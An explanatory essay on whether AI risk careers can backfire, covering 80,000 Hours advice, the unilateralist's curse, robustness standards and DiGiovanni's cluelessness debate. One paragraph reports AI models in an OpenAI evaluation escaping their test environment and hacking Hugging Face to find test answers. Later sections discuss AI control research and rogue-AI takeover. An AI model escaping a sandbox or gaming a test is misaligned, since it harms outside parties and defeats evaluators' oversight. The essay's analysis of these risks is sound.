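# Choosing AI risk career roles that are unlikely to backfire

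## How work meant to reduce AI risk can increase it

AI risk careers are jobs meant to make a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence less likely. They include computer security, policy work, forecasting, testing new models, and research on getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. Some of these jobs may instead make a catastrophe more likely, and career advisers have tried to work out which ones.

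Suppose a software engineer has four job offers. A company that builds leading AI models wants her to join its safety team, and a rival wants her to protect its models from theft. A forecasting institute wants her to estimate how fast AI will progress, and an independent evaluator wants her to test the companies' models for dangerous abilities. All four employers say the work reduces risk, but advisers think some of the jobs are more likely than others to cause harm.

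Most of the written advice comes from one nonprofit careers service, 80,000 Hours. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, overhauled in August 2024), it judges that the overwhelming majority of jobs at leading AI companies speed up the arrival of very powerful systems. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at catastrophic risk, such as safety research and security, and guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is. It thinks jobs with outside evaluators and government institutes generally have fewer of the downsides. *Loss of control*, the organisation's current account of the danger it worries about most, lists forecasting research among the useful careers.

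Companies are training AI systems to carry out longer and longer tasks without a reliable way to control which goals the systems acquire. A capable system with long-term goals of its own would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. If such systems came to outmatch people, humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out. Reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. 80,000 Hours concedes that it has so far seen no concrete signs that advanced systems will want to disempower humanity. People in the field also fear that someone will use AI to build biological weapons, or that a small group of people will use it to seize power.

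Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models. They aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, and competition pushes them to move quickly. They also have the strongest models and the most computing power for safety research, so the engineer still has reason to consider working for them.

An action *backfires* when someone takes it to reduce a risk and it leaves the world worse than it would have been otherwise. Whether an action backfires therefore depends on its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they hadn't. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives the example of a first-year medical student who takes charge of an injured pedestrian. The student seems to be helping, but a passer-by who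 was about to call an ambulance now doesn't, and the patient gets worse care. *Sign uncertainty* is doubt about whether an action's overall effect is good or bad, not about its size. *Acceleration* means making transformative AI arrive sooner, where transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Six routes to accidental harm

80,000 Hours describes six ways well-meaning people set back their own cause. Its examples come mostly from medicine, charity and its own early years, but each can also happen in AI work.

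People make mistakes, especially when they are new to a complicated area. A common mistake among newcomers is to publicise a threat in the hope of prompting policymakers to act, which also alerts people who would like to use it. Experienced people make mistakes too. 80,000 Hours describes an internal evaluation at OpenAI in which AI models broke out of their closed test environment and hacked into an outside company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The evaluation was meant to measure a danger, but it caused a real break-in, though little harm followed.

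A failure can also damage the reputation of the people and causes associated with it. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money to give it away, and FTX's collapse hurt the causes he had backed. On a smaller scale, an employee who argues badly for caution inside an AI company may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

Safety work can also increase risk by drawing money and people away from more useful work. 80,000 Hours notes that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute cannot match company salaries. A company safety team that hires a gifted evaluator may take her from a job where she would have done more to reduce risk, so the net effect can be negative even if the team's work is good.

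Early choices tend to persist. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy for managing risks as its models grew more capable, and within about a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had created similar frameworks. 80,000 Hours cites this as an example of a company leading its industry towards safer practice. Any flaw in Anthropic's policy would have spread across the industry in the same way, and three companies would then have had to correct it.

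Announcing a project can discourage others from starting similar ones. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping far more capable AI systems under control. The team reportedly never got the promised computing power, several senior members left in spring 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Nobody knows whether others held back from similar work because OpenAI seemed to be handling the problem. This kind of harm is very hard to detect because projects that never start leave no trace.

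The last way this work can increase risk is through poor coordination. Every newcomer to a field takes up colleagues' time, and trust is harder to maintain among people who barely know one another. 80,000 Hours put the number of people working on catastrophic AI risks at about 300 in 2022 and now estimates a few thousand. Most of them presumably do useful work, but more people also means more plans that can conflict.

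### Fragile fields

How much any of this matters depends on the field. 80,000 Hours calls some fields *fragile*, and expects unintended harm to concentrate in them. A field is more fragile if it:

- has no settled reputation or direction yet
- gives poor feedback, so that people cannot tell whether they are succeeding
- lacks expert consensus, so that outsiders judge it by the people involved
- conflicts with another group that could exploit its mistakes
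- handles information that is dangerous to spread
- is already going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock will probably make things worse

Global health does well by these tests because the field is huge, everyone accepts it as legitimate, and workers can often measure their results. AI policy and strategy does badly, and 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the riskiest work it recommends. People dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and a central aim is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict.

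Parts of that verdict are out of date. Loss of control is no longer a fringe subject, since the second International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts in 2026, names it as a risk category. A single clumsy paper can hardly set the direction of a field with thousands of people in it. The feedback problem remains, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a policy prevented, and so does the conflict. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, compares AI with global health in a passage reproduced in *Quotes*, a compilation of recent remarks on backfire. He says that some people want to give global health less priority, but in AI some coalition is trying to do the exact opposite of whatever a person is trying to do. He adds that most work in AI, including alignment research, ends up influencing policy somehow. If he is right,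 all four of the engineer's offers are at least partly in the fragile area.

### The unilateralist's curse

Careful individual judgement does not remove the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why with a simple model. Suppose several laboratories have all found the same technique, which makes AI systems both easier to control and more capable, and any of them can publish it alone. Suppose also that publication would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each laboratory estimates that value with a random error (normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

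One laboratory acting alone publishes wrongly only if its error exceeds +1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. If *N* laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 50% for four laboratories and 82% for ten. Everyone in the model means well, and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic laboratory determines whether publication happens.

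Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the laboratories pool their evidence, or take a majority vote and abide by it. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate of a project's value before it acts. If the true values of such projects are themselves spread around 0 with standard deviation 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can veto a project, because the most pessimistic party can then block a good one.

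One objection is that people who ignored their peers have sometimes done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have backed Ellsberg. They also accept that more conformity would make things worse in a group that already defers too much. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to consult peers before acting than to defer to them.

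The unilateralist's curse applies less directly to job offers than to publications. When an engineer joins an established evaluator, at least her employer also thinks the work is worthwhile. But a new organisation may need only one enthusiastic funder out of many, so the job may exist only because that funder overestimated the project's value. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent. People who read the same essays and attend the same conferences are likely to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them offers less protection than the model predicts.

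### Schmied's list

The six routes would apply to almost any cause. Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (19 June 2026) covers dangers specific to AI. Most of its items fall into five categories: acceleration, false reassurance, politics, concentration of power, and harm to AI systems themselves.

Safety work can speed up AI progress through "capabilities externalities", which are gains in what AI can do that arise as a side effect. Technical results, training programmes, funding and publicity can all produce them. People first raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and now raise it about evaluations and research into models' inner workings. The starkest example is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI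 and Anthropic. Whether faster progress is bad on balance is a separate dispute. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) treats the ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities as the thing to watch.

False reassurance includes safety-washing, where weak or misleading work makes a company look safer than it is. Sound work can also do harm. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a launch would earn a company 10, and an accident would cost the company 20 and everyone else 1,000. At a 60% chance of an accident, the company's expected accident loss is 12, more than it would earn, so it holds back. If safety researchers cut the chance to 10%, that expected loss falls to 2, so the company launches and exposes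 everyone else to an expected loss of 100. Wei Dai, whom *Quotes* also excerpts, has a related worry about solving safety problems that executives and officials can readily understand. They would probably not allow release while such problems remained open, so solving them brings release forward and leaves less time to solve more obscure problems.

Schmied calls governance work "obviously high-variance". Bad regulation can make matters worse, many interventions could raise the risk of great-power conflict, and activists can turn people against the cause.

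Concentration of power is harder to set aside because the harm can come from safety work that succeeds. A perfectly obedient AI system would help an owner with bad intentions carry them out, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. Schmied adds that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and that much safety work makes the human kind relatively more likely. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining Harvard's school of public policy, said in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira that he would therefore halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He still puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10% and supports a pause in AI development. Policies can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Having only a few AI developers makes regulation and coordination easier, as the policy researcher Helen Toner says in one of the *Quotes*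 extracts, but it lets very few people control a very powerful technology. Informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two, so someone at the low end could reasonably think a policy is harmful when someone at the high end thinks it is essential.

The most speculative group concerns AI systems that may have moral status, meaning that their welfare would matter for its own sake. If they do, methods for controlling them might cause suffering on a vast scale. Schmied thinks that even if they don't, attempts at control could make AI systems and people adversaries. Another risk, outside the five groups, is that the field's standards of honesty may slip as it grows and professionalises. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the list pointed out that security tools with privileged access have a long history of giving attackers new ways in, and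 that safety tools could do the same.

The list doesn't estimate how large or likely these possible harms are, so its length is no evidence that safety work does net harm. Schmied puts the chance that safety work has done net good so far at "maybe 60%", a figure he says he holds very loosely. Guest and colleagues, whose shorter list he names as the closest earlier one, are confident that precautions can keep alignment work very beneficial overall.

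### Karnofsky's odds

Schmied opens with Karnofsky's remark that the odds of doing good in AI are "worse than 51/49" and get closer to "50+ε%", or barely better than even, as more considerations come to light. The remark comes from 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 and released that October. The host, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether a well-defined safety project could be 60% likely to help, or whether 51% was closer. Karnofsky's claim was considerably narrower in context, because he was talking about people who hope to improve the next several billion years. Wiblin replied that over 20 to 50 years he would give work on alignment, interpretability or security about 60/40, while thinking it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of work makes no difference. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds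 become more reasonable as the scope shrinks.

These figures imply very different expected benefits. If the good and bad outcomes are equally big, the expected benefit is proportional to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of doing good. At 60% that is 0.2, at 51% it is 0.02, and at 50.1% it is 0.002. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, assumes better odds of doing good in its cost-effectiveness calculator. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* reports that the default settings give a large AI risk project a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. The project therefore has about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. These settings are placeholders for users to change and, like Karnofsky's and Wiblin's numbers, they are judgements that aren't based on a count of past projects.

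Karnofsky has a personal stake in the subject. He works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder. If everyone working on AI risk had near-even odds of doing good or harm, the charge that Anthropic does more harm than good would be weaker. Those odds would also apply to his own job, and he says he has to live with the possibility that his impact will turn out negative. He still calls AI safety a great cause to work in. He suggests farm animal welfare or global poverty to people who want a smaller but robustly positive impact.

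## What it means for a role to be robustly positive

People who call a job robustly positive may be making any of four claims:

- The job is *good on average*. Its possible benefits outweigh its possible harms after weighting each by its probability.
- The job is *unlikely to do harm*. The chance of a bad result is small, however bad that result might be.
- The job is *unable to do great harm*. Even the worst plausible result is mild.
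- The job is *good under every reasonable view*. Whichever reasonable account of the world is correct, we should expect the job to do good or at worst make no difference.

Strictly speaking, a job is robustly positive only if it is good under every reasonable view. An example with made-up numbers shows how much the four claims can differ.

Suppose the engineer has two offers left, role A and role B, and sees three ways the world might work. On an optimistic view, safety-minded staff make AI companies behave much better. On a middling view, they change little. On a pessimistic view, they mostly help a company move faster and look responsible. Role A scores +20, +2 and −15 on the three views, and role B scores +3, +2 and 0.

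If she gives the views weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, role A averages 7.6 and role B averages 2.1. If she is gloomier and uses 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, role A averages −1.1 and role B averages 1.3.

| Standard | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| Good on average | Yes with the first weights (7.6), no with the gloomier ones (−1.1) | Yes with both (2.1 and 1.3) |
| Unlikely to do harm | 20% or 50% chance that the harmful view is correct | No view on which it does harm |
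| Unable to do great harm | No, since it could score −15 | Yes, since its lowest score is 0 |
| Good under every reasonable view | No | Yes |

Role B meets all four standards, but role A can still be the better choice. Role A scores 17 points higher than role B on the optimistic view and 15 points lower on the pessimistic one, so its average is higher whenever the optimistic view is at least 0.88 times as probable as the pessimistic one. Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely should expect more good from role A.

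Whether role B is robustly positive also depends on which views are on the list. If the engineer learns of a fourth reasonable view on which role B scores −1, it stops being robustly positive. If she decides that the pessimistic view is unreasonable, role A becomes robustly positive. People can therefore disagree about whether a job is robustly positive because they disagree about which views are reasonable.

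Each score is also an average, so a job that scores +3 on the optimistic view might still do harm 40% of the time if that view is correct. A robustly positive job can therefore go badly wrong even if the person who took it made no mistake.

### Limiting downsides first

80,000 Hours advises people to drop any option that might have a big negative impact, then choose the remaining option with the most potential. It uses "big negative impact" to mean setting back a whole field or making things much worse, so a project that merely fails doesn't count. The engineer would drop role A because of the −15 and take role B.

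Following this advice loses her 5.5 points on average if the first set of weights is right, and gains her 2.4 if the gloomier set is right. If she thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right, role A is still 1.55 points better on average, so the advice needs some support beyond these averages.

One reason to prefer robustly positive roles is that estimates of benefits and harms can be wrong. The case for an option with large benefits and large harms depends on accurate estimates of both, which 80,000 Hours thinks people probably don't have. People may also have the wrong model of the situation, and there is no generally accepted theory of how to decide in that case. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends looking at a choice through several models. A good option should look good on many of them, or very good on one and roughly neutral on the others.

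Errors also affect some options more than others. People choose whichever option looks best, and it may look best partly because they have overestimated it. A closer look will usually bring their estimate nearer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. titotal (2026) explains in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that ranking options by noisy estimates inflates the ones at the top and favours the most uncertain.

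Correcting for regression to the mean can by itself reverse the engineer's choice. Suppose the true values of such jobs vary around 0 with a standard deviation *s* of 3, and her estimates have a typical error *e* of 6 for role A and 1.5 for role B. She corrects each estimate by multiplying it by *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), which lowers role A from 7.6 to about 1.5 and role B from 2.1 to about 1.7. The correction doesn't show that role A is harmful. It favours role B only because she knows more about role B, so it would give no such advantage to a safe-looking job whose effects are as hard to estimate as role A's.

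80,000 Hours also warns that options with large downsides tend to be controversial, so whoever takes one may be overriding colleagues' judgement, risking the whole field's reputation and making cooperation harder. It suggests asking informed people about a project and dropping it if a significant minority expects it to do serious harm. There is far less reason to drop it if they merely think it won't achieve much.

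The filter doesn't help when every option has a large downside. 80,000 Hours accepts that this happens, and that the options with the most upside often have the biggest downsides too. A strict filter might rule out every role in AI, where any of the six routes to accidental harm could turn a small mistake into a large setback. In that case, 80,000 Hours suggests building up skill before taking risks, generally by working in an area for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes project. It adds that people who already have the training and contacts may be the right ones to take on risky projects that others should avoid. Role A could therefore be a mistake for a newcomer but a good choice for her former supervisor.

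### Heavy tails of harm

How cautious to be depends partly on how common extreme harms are. Many effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, believe that the distribution of benefits has a heavy tail, meaning that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than typical ones. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) that the usual evidence for this, such as extreme examples and the lack of an efficient market in doing good, also supports a heavy tail of harms.

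They also argue that if someone with a very ambitious goal crowds out a more competent person who would have reached it, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

However, the loss needn't be as likely as the success. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1,000, and the newcomer has a 2% chance of making that happen and a 0.5% chance of stopping someone else who would have reached it. Her expected effect is +15. Kokotajlo and Oprea also point out that a project's impact often comes from multiplying many independent factors, which produces a few enormous values. That explains why some effects are huge, but is less informative about how many of the huge ones are harmful.

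Even so, rare disasters can outweigh many successes. Kokotajlo and Oprea say that a class of projects could do net harm even if almost all its members do good. If 99 projects in every 100 score +1 and the other scores −1,000, the average is about −9. Someone who checked 30 of them at random would have a 74% chance of finding only successes. So a type of job isn't robustly positive just because it is unlikely to do harm, and a good track record is weak evidence that the job can't do great harm.

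One reader of a forum post about the paper gave AI safety's part in the founding of the leading AI companies as an example from the harmful tail. Another replied that the companies' staff might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. The same event could belong in either tail, depending on what would have happened without it.

### DiGiovanni's argument

All four standards assume that someone can list the reasonable views and score a job on each. In a series of essays on what he calls *unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that no one can do this for an action's total consequences. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone. People can imagine others only in crude categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", that cover both much better and much worse worlds.

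In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out the argument in three premises about impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

1. **The normative premise.** To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour isn't enough.
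2. **The conceptual premise.** If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect her idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal. The actions are then incomparable. She shouldn't insist on a precise number or a best guess, because any she picked would be arbitrary.
3. **The empirical premise.** Our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

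Nobody is therefore justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. That includes preferring work on AI risk to doing nothing.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives a formal version. It represents a person's beliefs as a set *P* of probability distributions, because she has no good reason to single one out. Action *a* is better than action *b* only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in *P*. If neither action is better, and their expected values aren't equal under every distribution, the actions are incomparable.

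The engineer's two sets of weights are a small example of such a set. Role A is ahead by 5.5 on the first and behind by 2.4 on the second, so the roles are incomparable. This differs from a tie because an extra point for role B would break a tie, but here role A would still be ahead on the first set of weights.

Role B beats doing nothing because it averages 2.1 or 1.3, while role A doesn't because it averages 7.6 or −1.1. Yet the engineer has no impartial reason to choose role B over role A. DiGiovanni himself points out the odd result that a robustly positive action isn't necessarily preferable to one that isn't. If he is right, advisers who show that a job is robustly positive have shown only that it beats doing nothing.

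A job can also stop being robustly positive because taking it changes what someone else does. Suppose that by taking role B the engineer draws a colleague away from role A. On the first set of weights, her work in role B adds 2.1 but the colleague's leaving role A loses 7.6, for a total of −5.5. Role B is then no longer robustly positive, even though role A wasn't robustly positive itself.

DiGiovanni thinks real sets of beliefs are wide enough to make AI safety work incomparable with doing nothing. He distinguishes two ways such work can fail. It fails on *outcome robustness* if the result it aims for might not be an improvement. It fails on *implementation robustness* if it might not achieve that result, or might have side effects that outweigh it.

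His example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they have bad goals. Suppose it lowers the chance of a permanent takeover by rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by 1 point, one run by malevolent humans by 0.1, and everything else by 0.9. If those futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the research changes the expected value of the future by

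−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the answer becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air" to illustrate his point that nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

Control research can do harm even if, as many readers will insist, a benevolent human future couldn't be worth less than a rogue AI's. In another of his cases, which leaves the values unchanged, a takeover is worth 0.1, a benevolent human future 0.6 and the leftover category −0.2. Control research lowers the chance of takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to the benevolent future, the effect is +0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to the leftover category instead, perhaps because the research intensifies a race that ends in war, the effect is about −0.0003.

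He also argues that we can't get around the problem by assuming that unknown effects cancel out, because discovering a new one changes what we should think about the rest, and it is unclear in which direction. The possibilities people have noticed so far may also be a biased sample, since what occurs to them is influenced by a taste for action, personal interests and chance conversations.

Simple heuristics, such as preferring plans that need few steps to work, help only if the complicated effects are small or balance out, and he sees no reason to expect either. He thinks building capacity for later, by saving money or doing more research, has the same problem. Someone who looks for a robust plan might end up favouring a worse one than she would have otherwise.

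### Replies to the argument

Some critics say the argument proves too much. A commenter in a forum thread on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, about an earlier paper in the same debate, wrote that similar reasoning seems to apply to his own self-interest, yet he won't walk into the road without looking. DiGiovanni answers that people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded in similar cases before, which is true of crossing a road but not of improving the whole future of the universe.

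Much falls in between, including most of the work in an AI safety job. Jim Buhler argues in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) that nobody has said where understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. But two people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary, and he concedes that the empirical premise rests partly on intuitions that are hard to explain.

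Others defend acting on best guesses. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so perhaps our guesses about the long-term effects of our actions are slightly better than chance too, which would be enough to act on. DiGiovanni replies that this is weak evidence, and that there is no clear way to weigh it against the many other considerations. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think the range of reasonable beliefs is narrower than DiGiovanni does. In a passage he quotes, they doubt that any reasonable probability distribution would imply that efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

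History might help settle how wide the range should be. DiGiovanni relies on a pattern of discoveries that made work that had seemed good seem bad. In *AMA*, an online question session in July 2026, he gave the example that campaigns persuading people to eat less beef may lead them to eat more small animals, so that more animals suffer.

A questioner in that session doubted that such cases show unawareness. Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and the questioner recalled hearing in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, might be doing net harm by drawing attention to AI. On this account, people knew about the risk but misjudged its size. DiGiovanni answered that they knew of it only vaguely and underrated it because they couldn't see the specific ways it would happen. The questioner's examples give some reason to think the list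 of major risks is becoming more complete, but little reason to trust anyone's estimates of their size.

In August 2026 a competition for critiques of the argument received 76 essays. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. However, the judges weren't neutral, since DiGiovanni was one of them and he credits another judge, Jesse Clifton, with key points in his own argument.

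Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that uses DiGiovanni's own rule. If an option isn't the best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other options will usually beat it under all of them. Suppose the set has two distributions. Job X is worth +20 under the first and −15 under the second, job Y is worth −15 under the first and +20 under the second, and job Z is worth +1 under both. Neither X nor Y beats Z under both distributions, but a coin toss between X and Y does, because its expected value is 2.5 under each. Thornley concludes that some impartial preferences are justified after all, and that people should choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

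This is a problem for the advice to limit downsides first, which would rule out X and Y and keep Z. The coin toss is good under every view even though it has a 50% chance of scoring −15. Few people would choose a career by coin toss, but a community can get a similar result by having half its members take each job, as long as the harm from one job doesn't undo the good from the other.

Clifton liked the argument but thought that being best under one distribution was very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one distribution but terrible under another, where it would be better to leave and push for a pause in AI development. With the engineer's two sets of weights, Thornley's rule would exclude doing nothing but allow both role A and role B, so it would not help her choose between them.

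Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) drops the unanimity requirement and allows one option to be better than another *to a degree*. One measure it suggests is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Role A's range is −1.1 to 7.6 and role B's is 1.3 to 2.1, so the measure favours role A by (3.25 − 1.7)/(4.35 + 0.4), or about 0.33.

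Clifton worries that nobody can say where the ranges end. If the engineer also allows weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, role A's range reaches down to −4.6 and role B's to 1.0. The measure drops to about −0.01, which very slightly favours role B. Vinding is right that the verdict changes gradually, whereas the unanimity rule's would flip abruptly. But the choice still depends on how much pessimism counts as reasonable.

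The essay that shared second place with Vinding's, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a form of *bracketing*, which means basing a decision on the consequences one can assess and setting the rest aside. In this version, an act is preferable if it is better for someone and worse for no one, leaving out people for whom its effects are unclear. Clifton and DiGiovanni doubt it will give much guidance, since most acts are good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

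### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap* (2026) tests the argument with simulations. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the essay and the code, and the software engineer who entered the essay in the competition reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses among ten projects whose values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about half do harm. It can also do nothing, which is worth 0. Each time it tries a project, it gets a noisy signal of that project's value. It makes 500 choices in each of 300 runs. An agent with precise beliefs earned about 661 on average. A second agent had a wide range of beliefs and acted only when a project looked good under all of them. It never acted and earned 0, because without acting it never got the information that would have narrowed its beliefs. A third agent had the same range of beliefs but picked at random among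 options that no other option clearly beat. It earned about 670.

The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. *The Learning Trap* accepts that DiGiovanni is right about choices of this kind.

The third compares two policies over *T* steps. An agent can stay in familiar territory and gain 1 per step, or try something unfamiliar once. With probability *p* the new territory is worth 2 per step, and otherwise the agent loses 50 once and goes back. Exploring has the higher expected value roughly when *pT* is greater than 50(1 − *p*). The agent needs *p* to be above 0.84 if it has 10 steps, but only above 0.09 if it has 500. If the agent has 500 steps and knows only that *p* lies between 0.15 and 0.9, exploring is better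 across that whole range, so it passes DiGiovanni's own test without a best guess for *p*.

DiGiovanni objected that he had never recommended inaction, only denied that there is an impartial reason for or against it. He added that learning about some new considerations doesn't mean learning about all those that could reverse the verdict, and that nobody knows how long *T* is, so the benefits might arrive too late to make up for harm done while exploring. The engineer who entered the essay accepted the first point and said they disagreed mainly about how much people can learn.

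The simulations are probably more useful for finding a suitable job than for predicting its effect on the world. In a few months with an evaluator, the engineer can learn whether she is good at the work and whether companies act on the evaluator's findings, but not whether the work prevented a catastrophe. The simulated harms are also limited. The agent loses one step at a time on a bad project and at most 50 in unfamiliar territory, whereas a job that helps start an arms race might do irreversible damage.

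The results still count against the most sweeping form of the argument. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as strange that even trying to become less clueless would be no better justified than acting at random. Learning can go wrong, but the author sees no reason why it would go wrong much more often for impartial altruists than for everyone else.

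### Choosing a job when the argument might be right

If DiGiovanni's argument succeeds, the engineer can't justify either role by its total consequences, and a critic can't justify telling her that a job at an AI company makes the universe worse on balance. The advice to drop options with large downsides also loses its impartial justification, since role B is no better than role A when judged by total consequences.

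She would still have reasons to choose. DiGiovanni says honesty, compassion and other values continue to matter, so she could turn down a job that required her to mislead the public. She could also adopt a narrower aim, such as lowering the chance that AI kills people alive today. His argument is much weaker against aims like that, because fewer unknown effects are relevant to them. But the field has never had an AI catastrophe to learn from, so even over 20 years she would have only part of the understanding and track record he asks for.

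The argument has influenced some career choices. One reader in the Forum discussion, who works on animal welfare, said they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety if they hadn't read DiGiovanni's essays.

If the argument fails, what she should do depends on which premise fails. DiGiovanni thinks people who reject the normative premise in favour of bracketing should arguably turn to causes with near-term benefits. For the engineer, that might mean protecting people from AI systems already in use. If the empirical premise fails only for cautious steps, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, she should take those steps and be wary of popular jobs if the case for them still depends on arbitrary guesses.

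If the conceptual premise fails, best guesses are legitimate and she can compare averages again. She would then have to weigh as many considerations as she can, including far-fetched ones, and correct for her own errors. Before those corrections, role A has the better average if she thinks the optimistic view is at least 0.88 times as likely as the pessimistic one. She would need to find out how much safety staff help AI companies move faster, and how much harm that does.

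## The rule against speeding up AI

80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its primary effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely, and thinks it applies in many cases but not all.

The rule covers most jobs at frontier AI companies. Researchers and engineers who build stronger models speed up progress directly. Staff in sales, marketing, fundraising and recruitment do so indirectly, because a more successful company can spend more on its next model. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

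All four of the engineer's offers seem to fall outside the rule, because their main purpose is to reduce risk. But 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other jobs instead. Suppose the company that wanted the engineer for its safety team now asks her to help train its next model. The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. A catastrophe is more likely if transformative AI arrives sooner.
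2. The job would make it arrive sooner.
3. If she refused, other people would not do all of the same work.
4. The good she would do in the job, or because of it, would not make up for the harm.

### Whether an earlier arrival is more dangerous

The usual argument against speeding up AI is that safety work takes time. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of experts' answers about jobs that advance AI, Expert 3 imagines a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and 10 years with it. In this scenario, humanity lasts only 5 years after inventing AGI. Researchers can solve half the problem in those 5 years, so they must solve the other half before AGI arrives, which takes 10 years. If AGI is exactly 10 years away, each year of acceleration leaves 5% of the problem unsolved.

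The main objection, known as the *hardware overhang* argument, is that slowing AI down now could make later progress faster and more dangerous. Computing power may keep growing while research slows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and researchers discovered a crucial method two years late, companies would by then be adding about six times as much capacity each quarter and could scale the method up almost at once. Safety researchers would then have less time to work with models that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous.

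In Expert 3's example, each year after AGI is worth two years before it, so slowing AI down by a year would be a mistake if it shortened the final 5 years by more than six months.

Chip production might not keep growing if AI research slowed, though, because companies buy chips to build and sell better AI. The argument also doesn't support jobs that expand the chip supply, since these make any overhang larger. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI has used similar reasoning to defend moving quickly while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large computing ventures. It takes this as a reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, but not as a refutation of the argument.

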